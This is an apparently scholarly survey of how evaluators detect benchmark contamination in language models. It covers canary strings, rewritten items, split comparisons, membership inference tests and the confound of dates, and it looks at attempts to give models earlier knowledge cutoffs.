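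A model that can reproduce BIG-bench's canary string may not have trained on the benchmark's tasks. BIG-bench's creators wanted people to include the string when they discussed the benchmark, and some later benchmarks built it into their own markers, so a model could have learned it from a blog post that contained no test items. A model could also have trained on test items without seeing the string, since anyone who copies a question into a forum is likely to omit it.

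Google filters by the text of benchmark questions rather than by these strings, so it also catches copies without a marker. According to the LessWrong post, this method is weaker, because pages about a benchmark may give away a lot without quoting a question. A commenter who says he has direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger, but would use both methods. Using both seems right, because each catches documents that the other misses.

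### New items and altered items

A more direct way to check a public benchmark for inflated scores is to write a second one like it. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for GSM8K. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solve them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the strongest did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops on the new problems, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

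GSM8K has since become too easy for this comparison to be very useful. In the K2-Horizon developers' tests, their largest model and four other leading open models all scored between 90% and 95%. At that level, memorisation can add little to a score, and with about 1,200 new and 1,300 old problems, a gap of less than two points could be due to chance. The method still works for harder benchmarks if the new items are as difficult as the old ones and stay private.

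Altering known items takes less work. An evaluator might change the ferry question to 37 cars per trip and 1,998 cars in total. A model that had memorised the answer 5 would get this wrong, but so might a model that had never seen the question and is bad at long division. Adding that the ferry is 12 years old could also confuse a model that tries to use every number in a question. In both cases the drop shows brittleness, meaning that the model's skill depends on easy numbers or familiar wording, but it isn't evidence of a leak.

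Applying the same changes to new items helps to separate the two. The figures in this example are invented:

| Items | Original form | Altered form | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| New items of the same kind | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

This is a difference-in-differences comparison with the new items as the control. If the alterations make both sets harder by the same amount, 6 of the 16 points come from having seen the public items. With 500 items of each kind and independent errors, the margin of error on those 6 points is about 7, so the evaluator would need more items to rule out chance.

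Memorisation can also make a model do worse on altered items than if it had never seen the originals. Hubble provides evidence for this with WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fits a blank. The questions come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. Models trained on one question of a pair did worse on the other than on unrelated questions. Changing the format had a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues planted items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. The drop in score from original to altered items can therefore be larger than the amount by which memorisation raised the original score.

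A small drop in score on rewritten items doesn't prove that the original score is clean either. Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on MuSR by training on reworked puzzles, so they would probably have done well on another reworked version too. Even when altering the items removes the effect of memorisation, as rewriting seemed to do for GPT-4o's programming problems, the public score remains as inflated as before.

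### Comparing the parts of one benchmark

Most benchmarks are split into parts, such as a development set for adjusting a system and a test set for the final score. If the parts are equally hard but only one has leaked, the model will do better on the leaked part.

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, used this to audit AfriXNLI, a benchmark mostly in African languages. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. AfriXNLI's creators translated part of an older benchmark, XNLI, and kept some of the original languages. Ogunade first compared the texts and found 1,047 of the 1,050 English examples word for word in XNLI. Ogunade then checked the published descriptions of three models, all trained on data of this kind. The MiniLM and mDeBERTa descriptions mention XNLI's development set, while the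 XLM-R-large description mentions data in 15 languages but not which parts. Finally, Ogunade scored each model on the two parts separately.

| Model | English, development | English, test | Swahili, development | Swahili, test | 15 languages not in XNLI, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7% | 76.0% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 41.0% |
| mDeBERTa | 100.0% | 89.0% | 99.3% | 74.2% | 54.5% |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 52.3% |

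MiniLM and mDeBERTa did much better on the development set than on the test set, as expected from their descriptions. XLM-R-large has almost no gap between the two, which on its own would fit a model that had seen neither set or both. Its scores make it much more likely that it had seen both. It got all 600 English test items right, which is hard to explain by ability alone because the labels in this kind of task often depend on a judgement call. Its lower score of 52.3% in the other languages is weaker evidence, because the model may know those languages less well. Ogunade treats exposure as established for MiniLM and mDeBERTa and as an inference for XLM-R-large, and excludes English, French and Swahili from the rest of the study for all three models.

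The test data for the remaining 15 languages is not entirely clean. The sentences are translations of pairs that may have been in the models' training data in English, and a search for matching words would not reveal this overlap. Ogunade kept these languages because no cleaner benchmark covered as many African languages.

### What developers report

Developers can report which test items were in their training data, which outsiders could otherwise only guess, but these reports can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected this to say that the training data had combined the public training and test sets. It also replaced the public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training.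 Using the semi-private set rules out direct recall of the items, but training on similar puzzles could still have led to shallow generalisation.

Anthropic has also begun to look for memorised answers in its models' output. According to an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company filters its training data, including images, but accepts that some leakage is inevitable. For SWE-bench, where a model repairs faults in real software, another Claude model compares each repair with the official one and rates how likely the first model is to have memorised it. This is useful for long repairs with arbitrary details. For a one-line repair, a match is weak evidence of memorisation, because two programmers working independently will often write the same line.

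Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions deduplication and classification among the methods used to clean the training data. Deduplication limits how often a leaked item appears, which matters a lot if 16 copies add 21 points to a score and one copy adds about 1. But it keeps one copy of everything, so it cannot replace a search for test items. The card also publishes the blocklist used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that it lists under web search. A blocklist can limit only acquired contamination.

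### Which checks to run first

An evaluator should first find out where the benchmark's items came from and what the developer says about the training data. This takes almost no effort, and it would have been enough for MiniLM and mDeBERTa. The evaluator should then compare scores on the different parts of the benchmark, because this needs no new items or special access.

If the training data is available, the evaluator can then search it for matching words and after that for matching meanings, starting with the fine-tuning data, where a leak probably does the most damage and a full search is feasible. Without the data, the evaluator can use completion prompts and marker strings instead. If any of these checks shows that a large part of the benchmark has leaked, the evaluator should go straight to new items, since refining the evidence would add little.

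New items are expensive, but they are worth writing when an important decision depends on the score, even if the earlier checks find nothing, because those checks can all miss reworded text. Testing with altered items comes last because the results are hard to interpret until the evaluator has new items to alter in the same way.

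## Tests of whether a model saw a text, and why dates mislead them

When a model's training data is private, evaluators can't search it for matching text, but they can still measure how well the model predicts a test item. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so text from the training data tends to get a higher probability than similar text from elsewhere. Membership tests, which researchers usually call membership inference attacks, use this difference. The simplest one averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens and counts the text as seen if the average is above a threshold.

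However, the average also depends heavily on how predictable the text is. Any language model can predict most of a standard copyright notice, and a model will still predict a list of chemical names poorly after training on it once. Some tests try to correct for this by comparing the model's average with a smaller model's, or with the text's compressed size, since text that compresses well is usually easy to predict.

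### Min-K% and its correction

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test that ignores the easy words. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, whereas training on the text would have raised the probability of those words. Their test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens:

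Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | the tokens before it)

The sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. A higher score (closer to 0) suggests that the model trained on the text.

Suppose a sentence begins "The ferry ran" and the test scores the next five tokens. These probabilities are invented:

| Model | aground | off | the | Norwegian | coast |
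|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the sentence | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Has seen it | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

With k = 40, the test uses the two least likely tokens, "off" and "Norwegian". The first model scores (ln 0.50 + ln 0.02)/2 = −2.30 and the second (ln 0.50 + ln 0.32)/2 = −0.92. The averages over all five tokens are closer together, at −1.09 and −0.53. Shi and colleagues settled on k = 20, which would leave only "Norwegian" in this example.

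The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Min-K% averaged 0.72 over five open models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity and 0.5 for guessing. It worked better on larger models and longer texts, and worse when the training set was larger or the text appeared in it less often. This makes benchmarks harder to audit, since many test items are short and may appear only once or twice among trillions of tokens.

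Benchmark builders have used the test anyway. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to support the claim that its new datasets were largely absent from models' pretraining data. The paper states the rule backwards, counting a high score as a sign that the text was unseen. If the code also applied the rule backwards, every verdict would be reversed.

Min-K% also tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, addressed a related weakness, which is that the same probability can mean different things in different places. They compare each token with the alternatives the model could have chosen:

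token score = (ln p(token) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. The test then averages the lowest k% of these scores, as before.

Suppose the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. If eight other tokens have 0.1 each, the actual token is the most likely one, and its score is +2. If a single other token has the remaining 0.8, that token is much more likely, and the actual token's score is −2. Min-K% would score the actual token the same in both cases.

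On Shi and colleagues' benchmark, the correction raised average AUC by 6 to 10 points. But in a later comparison on five other open models, in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), both methods had average AUCs between 0.56 and 0.62, with Min-K% ahead on short texts and Min-K%++ on the longest. Min-K%++ also needs probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which companies do not provide for closed models.

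### Old text against new text

To check a membership test, researchers need texts that they already know the model did or did not train on. Shi and colleagues used dates to build such a benchmark, WikiMIA. It has 394 Wikipedia event pages created before 2017, which most models had probably trained on, and 394 created after the start of 2023, which the models they tested could not have seen.

The two groups differ in date as well as membership. A model with a 2022 cutoff was trained on a great deal of text about the events of 2015 and none about those of 2023. It will therefore predict almost any page about 2015 better than one about 2023, even if neither page was in its training data. A test that only distinguished old text from new would still appear to detect training data.

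Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, suggested early on that a gap in time between seen and unseen texts explained the high scores. They also found that seen and unseen text are not clearly separate even without such a gap. On average, unseen Wikipedia and arXiv texts shared over 30% of their 7-grams with the training data.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed the effect of dates directly. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile but not on its official validation set. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but only about 0.5 when both the seen and unseen Wikipedia texts came from the Pile. They then replaced WikiMIA's older, supposedly seen pages with Wikipedia text from the validation set. The AUC was again about 0.7, even though Pythia had trained on neither group.

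### Baselines that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well one could do on such benchmarks without using the model. One of their baselines extracts every date mentioned in a text and labels the text "seen" if they all fall before 2023. On WikiMIA it identified 52.3% of the seen pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The best published membership test identified 43.2% at the same false positive rate. A simple classifier based only on which words occur in a text identified 94.7%.

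They did the same for seven other datasets. The table gives either AUC or the share of seen items found at a fixed false positive rate (FPR).

| Dataset | Seen items | Unseen items | Measure | Best published test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from before 2017 | Pages from 2023 onwards | Found at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
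| Temporal Wiki | Pages from before March 2020 | Pages from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Found at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Found at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
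| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English | Found at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books online before February 2019 | Old books added later | Found at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

In three rows the blind baseline is ahead by less than a point, which could be chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the word classifiers learned from labelled examples of both groups and Min-K% did not. Even so, a blind baseline should do no better than guessing. Where it does much better, a membership test's good score is no evidence that the test detects training, even if that score is higher than the baseline's.

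The Gutenberg row shows how small a dating clue can be. The dataset's builders matched the books by original publication date, from 1850 to 1910. But Project Gutenberg, the site the books came from, had changed the links in its preface from ".htm" to ".html", so the preface revealed when a book went online. Even using only the books' text, the baseline found 16.6%.

The BookMIA row affects a well-known finding by Shi and colleagues. They used these books to set a threshold for Min-K%, applied it to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books, and concluded that GPT-3 had trained on most of the excerpts from nearly 90 of them. GPT-3 may well have trained on those excerpts, but the threshold separated older books from books published in 2023, which a list of words can also do.

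Researchers have kept using these benchmarks. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates its new test on WikiMIA, but also on MIMIR, the collection by Duan and colleagues. A 2024 update of WikiMIA only moved the dates, so it probably has the same flaw. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges this while reporting results on the update.

### Pooling weak signals over a whole dataset

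Maini and colleagues concluded that testing single texts was nearly hopeless but that combining many weak signals might work. In their example, a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on a published book. The novelist supplies passages from the book and unpublished drafts that the company cannot have had. An arbiter divides each collection in half and computes 52 membership scores, including Min-K%, for every passage in the first halves. The arbiter fits a linear regression to those scores to find which ones separate the book from the drafts. The arbiter then applies the regression to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the book looks more like training data than the drafts do.

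A small calculation shows why pooling helps. Suppose seen passages score 0.1 standard deviations higher than unseen ones on average. For a single pair of passages, the AUC is only 0.53. With n passages in each group, the difference in means divided by its standard error is

z = 0.1 / √(2/n)

which is 0.7 for 100 passages and 2.2 for 1,000, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. On Pythia, 1,000 texts were enough to detect training on each of the Pile's 20 parts. When the researchers compared two halves of the validation data, neither of which the models had seen, they got no false positives.

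Pooling magnifies a bias just as much. If the drafts were written two years after the book, and that alone shifts the scores by 0.1 standard deviations, z is also 2.2. Maini and colleagues therefore require the two collections to come from the same distribution, meaning that they differ only as two random samples of the same material would. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto et al., 2024) extended the method to single long documents by pooling their paragraphs, but it needed 1,000 texts known to be in the training data and 1,000 known not to be, which an outsider seldom has.

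Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid the need for a second collection. Their method, CoDeC, measures how well a model predicts an item by itself and then again with another item from the same dataset placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item shows what such items look like and usually improves the prediction. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. For each item x,

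Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it

and the CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. The researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%.

CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. But the unseen datasets all came from after the models' cutoffs, and many were of a different kind from the training data, such as recent benchmarks. Comparing an item with others from its own dataset removes some of the effect of dates but perhaps not all, because an example probably helps more when the material is recent and unfamiliar. The fine-tuning experiments, in which scores rose above 90% every time, are better evidence because they used the same dataset before and after training.

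In those experiments, a model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, and they regard sensitivity to related text as useful. Because of this sensitivity, CoDeC may not distinguish a developer who trained on a benchmark's public training set, which is usually allowed, from one who trained on the test set.

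### Why a false positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests would not solve the underlying problem. Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a text has to show that the test would rarely give the same result if the developer had left the text out. This would require retraining the model many times without the text, which no outsider can do. Researchers instead estimate the false positive rate from other texts that the model has not seen, but this estimate can be wrong even when those texts have the same dates as the text in question. Suppose chance events in training would lead half of all models to predict a certain article very well without having seen it, while no model predicts any other unseen article as well. Testing one model on 1,000 other unseen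 articles would give a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for this article is 50%.

One response to the problem of dates is to compare texts from just before a model's cutoff with texts from just after it, as in the month-against-month row above. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that the result then applies only to texts from that month. The true cutoff for the source of the texts may also be earlier or later than the stated one, and a model is unlikely to have memorised much of what came out just before its cutoff. Texts published only a month apart can still differ visibly. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a deadline that month.

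They also object to using unpublished drafts. Imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random, and that Leo Osborne had been equally likely. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict the published version better, because the name Harry Potter appears so often on the rest of the web. This flaw is serious for a copyright claim but matters less for a benchmark, because contamination includes other text that reveals the answers, and an evaluator wants to know about that too.

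The paper accepts three kinds of evidence. One is verbatim output that is too long and too unusual to be chance. Another is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that the owner adds before publication and later looks for in the model's output. The third is a random marker string. Unlike the BIG-bench string, which developers can filter out, this one works best if nobody notices it. The owner draws one string at random from a large set, publishes it with the data, and later ranks all the possible strings by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the published string, then

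chance that it ranks in the top k ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

With 1,000 possible strings, counting a top-ten rank as evidence that the model saw the text gives a false positive rate of at most 1% for any model. But the owner has to add the string before publication, so this test cannot help with benchmarks that are already public.

### An audit of three methods

An evaluator choosing between benchmarks can use a test that falls short of a court's standard of proof, as long as it is usually right on models with known training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (June 2026) checked whether three methods meet this standard in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. Across 25 models, the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

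Besides dataset inference and CoDeC, they tested a variant called post-hoc dataset inference, which creates its own unseen texts. It trains a small generator on part of the suspect dataset and uses it to write new endings for real openings. It then checks whether the audited model's probabilities help to distinguish real endings from generated ones better than the wording alone does.

The table covers two of the experiments. In one, the researchers tested four Pythia models on four parts of the Pile, with 2,000 texts for each. In the other, they tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on the training and test sets of GSM8K, MMLU and the reading benchmark DROP. Of these sets, only GSM8K's training set was in OLMo 2's documented training data. The last row is calculated from the same cases.

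| Method | What it needs besides token probabilities | Correct on the Pile | Correct on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | Unseen texts from the same distribution | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | Enough text to train a good generator | 12 of 32 | 13 of 18 |
| CoDeC | Other items from the dataset | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always answering "not seen" | Nothing | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

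Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the seen and unseen texts are random samples of the same material. Its four errors were all on web pages, where it missed the training data at every model size. On the benchmarks, where the test set served as the unseen texts, it flagged every training set, including those of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method picks up differences in difficulty, style or construction between a benchmark's training and test sets. Some of the six apparent false positives could be correct if the web data contained undocumented copies, as happened with ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's data. Because the method flagged every training set, its results do not show which explanation is right.

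Post-hoc dataset inference failed because it had too little text. With only 2,000 texts, the generated endings were so poor that a classifier could spot them from the wording alone, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.90, and the audited model's probabilities added little. When the researchers used endings from a generator trained on nearly all the available text, correct answers on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Most benchmarks are far too small to train such a generator.

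CoDeC can show that a model has learned a kind of material, but it can't reliably separate two halves of one benchmark, because both are the same kind of material. It flagged everything from the Pile, whether or not the models had trained on it. On GSM8K, it flagged the test set at two of the three model sizes and the training set at only one. The fine-tuning experiments on MMLU had pointed to the same limitation.

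Misses were common too. Dataset inference failed to detect the training set of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models tested. Among models with undisclosed data, Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training set, and Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train it on that set. This conclusion looks too confident. Gemma's low CoDeC scores also support it, but neither method is reliable enough for a negative result to be strong evidence. Their general advice is more cautious. They recommend using CoDeC only to compare many models on one dataset, and they consider a developer's documentation the most reliable evidence.

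### Books behind a paywall

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, had to rely on dates but made an unusual effort to check how the dates affected their results. They tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on the paywalled parts of books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. Using a test called DE-COP, they showed the model a paragraph from a book alongside three paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked which was the original. They repeated the question with the options in all 24 orders, averaged the results for each book, and compared books published before and after the model's training cutoff.

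On the paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the comparison uses 24 books and only five of them came out after the cutoff.

DE-COP reduces the effect of dates by design, since a paragraph and its paraphrases mention the same people, products and years. Rosenblat and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-4o mini, which has the same October 2023 cutoff as GPT-4o, and got an AUC of 0.56. If the older books were simply easier to recognise, the smaller model should have shown some of the same advantage. This control is weaker than it looks, though, because smaller models also memorise less and are worse at spotting paraphrases. Rosenblat and colleagues then had two other models, instead of Claude, paraphrase a sample of the paragraphs. GPT-4o's AUC on that sample rose from 0.74 to 0.81 with one model and 0.85 with the other, so the result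 doesn't depend on Claude's style.

The most useful check was to pretend that the cutoff fell on other dates. Gradual changes in writing should produce similar results wherever the books are divided. Earlier dates gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for individual paragraphs, and the real cutoff gave 0.635. This difference is consistent with the model having seen the earlier books, although the interval around 0.635 starts at 0.504. Some later dates gave higher AUCs than the real cutoff, which should not happen if all the later books were unseen. The researchers found that two of the five later books had been partly available before the cutoff, because O'Reilly sells draft chapters early. Treating them as unseen probably lowered the AUC. Without one of those books, GPT-4o's AUC on all the text rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

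The researchers also checked for effects of style. GPT-4o recognised paywalled text better than the free previews, but this may reflect style rather than what OpenAI had collected, because the previews consist largely of chapter openings, with phrases such as "in this chapter". When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, the advantage disappeared (0.80 for the free text and 0.74 for the paywalled text). They now treat the original difference as secondary.

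A bias could remain despite these checks, because some writers may have used a language model for books published in 2024. That would make their paragraphs harder to tell from machine paraphrases. GPT-4o would then do worse on the later books even if it had not trained on the earlier ones, and false cutoffs in 2021 or 2022 would not reveal this bias. The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o had seen some of these books, but that evidence depends on three later books with no known early release.

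### When a membership test is informative

A membership test is most informative when chance alone decided which texts were available for training. A benchmark builder can arrange this by writing 2,000 items, publishing a random 1,000 and keeping the rest private. The two halves then have the same dates, topics, authors and difficulty. If a later model predicts the published half clearly better than the private half, it has very probably trained on the published items or on text about them.

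For benchmarks that are already public, the evaluator has to check for other explanations of a membership test's result. If a blind baseline such as a word count can separate the suspect items from the unseen ones, a membership test on the same items will be hard to interpret. The evaluator should also run the test on a control model released before any of the items appeared. If the control also predicts the suspect items better than the unseen ones, the difference lies in the texts. Failing either check is a good reason to discard the result, although a result that passes both may still be biased.

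The evaluator also needs at least several hundred items and, for most of the methods, token probabilities. They need evidence that the test can detect the expected amount of exposure, for example from running it on an open model deliberately trained on similar items. Without that evidence, a negative result does little to show that the model did not see the text.

Withholding a random half of a benchmark makes a membership test trustworthy but less necessary, because the evaluator can compare the model's accuracy on the two halves. With 1,000 items in each half and accuracy around 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. A membership test might still detect exposure that raised the score by less than that, or not at all.

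## Giving a model an earlier cutoff

Uncontaminated test items are scarce, and each new model makes more of them unusable. Old questions with known outcomes are plentiful, so some evaluators try to move the model's cutoff back. They can tell a finished model to ignore everything it learned after a chosen date, or train a model only on text from before that date. Giving an instruction takes almost no effort and works with any model, but it leaves the later knowledge in place. Training on dated text keeps most of that knowledge out, but researchers have so far done it only with fairly small models.

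### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests such instructions on four tasks. In one, a model predicts a large technology company's share price a year after the pretended date. In another, it gives the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as a shipwreck, that happened a week, a month or a year after the pretended date. In the other two, it gives facts about a Wikipedia topic and lists notable computer science papers, all from before the pretended date.

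A price counts as leaked if it is within 3% of the real one, and an event date if it is exactly right. For these two tasks, Liu and colleagues use only answers that the model can recall when there is no cutoff. In the lists, a claim leaks if nobody could have verified it until after the cutoff, and

leakage rate = (responses with at least one leaked claim) / (all responses)

The table shows the leakage rate when the prompt only sets the date, followed by the rate when it also forbids later information.

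| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Events a week later | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Events a year later | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Notable papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

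GPT-4o's improvement on share prices is misleading. The average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, so some of its new answers must have been absurd. Gemini's average distance rose only from $78 to $85, so its answers look more like real forecasts made without knowing the answer.

The instruction did not help with papers. Having the model check and rewrite its own list reduced the share of lists with at least one late paper to about 40% for Claude and Gemini, but left GPT-4o at 81%. These figures overstate how many of the papers were late. If each paper had an independent 25% chance of being late, a list of five would contain at least one late paper 76% of the time. Even so, a model that cannot keep later papers off a list will probably also have trouble excluding information about which papers became influential.

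Models leaked more about events just after the cutoff than about events a year later. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble placing events before or after a nearby date. The event questions describe what happened, so a person living at the cutoff could only reply that they didn't know. These questions therefore test whether a model follows the instruction when the question itself states the forbidden fact, which is easier than keeping that fact out of a forecast.

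Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the harder case, in which the question doesn't mention the later event that the model has to ignore. They told a model that its knowledge ended in 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic. Across 689 questions of this kind, three models changed their answers 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 82.5% when the question asked directly about a fact from after the cutoff.

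On a third set, about words whose meanings had changed, the success rate was 70.0%. This is less impressive than it looks, because Gao and colleagues counted any movement towards the old meaning as a success, and a random change of wording could produce that about half the time.

Models trained to reason at length did better on the indirect questions. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of them, compared with 15.2% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. But asking an ordinary model to think step by step can lower its accuracy. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that it cut GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on these questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning leads the model to bring up events from after the cutoff. Asking the model instead to restate its cutoff in a sentence, and then recall a relevant fact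 with its date, raised the rate to 66.4%.

The rates depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' study and on 56.7% of those in the later study by Asai and colleagues, who kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

They also built a set of 900 historical events and asked the model whether each had ever happened, with the cutoff set up to nine years before the event. With their combined prompt, Llama 3.3 correctly answered "no" about 90% of the time. However, "no" was always the right answer when there was a cutoff, so a prompt that made the model deny everything would have scored 100%. The test also needs events from before the cutoff.

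### Clean reasoning and contaminated forecasts

A model can leave out facts from after the cutoff and still use them to reach its answer. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* therefore measured the accuracy of forecasts instead of checking answers for later facts. Nine models answered about 200 questions settled before all their training cutoffs and about 275 settled after them. They were instructed to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, and the two sets were equally hard, the models would have done equally well on both. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score.

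When the models reasoned step by step under the cutoff, about 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Models trained to reason referred to later events slightly less often than the others but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067. So an evaluator can't rule out leakage by reading the reasoning.

Memorised outcomes may not explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Stadie's models also did better on older questions when none of them could have seen the answers. Comparing two models on the same questions is more convincing. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

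DeepSeek may have used information about the outcomes, or only more background from the months before them. Either would break the instruction not to use anything from after 2022.

### Training only on earlier text

Researchers have trained several families of models only on text published before a set date. In 2024, Suproteem Sarkar released StoriesLM, which was trained on old newspapers and has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. Drinkall and colleagues released Time Machine GPT, a series with more recent cutoffs, in the same year. Economists have been especially interested in such models, because a model trained on text that reveals later share prices can make a bad trading strategy look good.

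One of the two ways to make a series of models with yearly cutoffs is to save copies, called checkpoints, during a single training run. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) made ChronoGPT this way in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They trained a model on text up to the end of 1999, saved a checkpoint, continued with text from 2000, saved another, and so on. This takes little compute, but the 2024 checkpoint has had much more training than the 1999 one, so it may do better for reasons unrelated to knowledge of later events.

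In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The models differ mainly in the dates of their text, which makes comparisons between years fairer, but each model took about 2,000 GPU hours to train.

They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, so the training data still includes plenty of old text. But a copy made in 2015 cannot contain anything written in 2016, even if somebody edited the live page later.

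Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge from after the cutoff, because people or recent models usually write the examples. Yan and colleagues had a recent model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a list of function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This rule makes leaks less likely but doesn't exclude them, although Yan and colleagues say it keeps out any information beyond the source. A model can still combine words from the source into a new claim. For example, an article from before an election may contain every word needed to name the winner.

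### How later text gets into an old model

With older cutoffs, text written after the cutoff can still get into the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had filtered the text for anachronisms, but some books are misdated in the catalogue, and others have modern introductions or footnotes.

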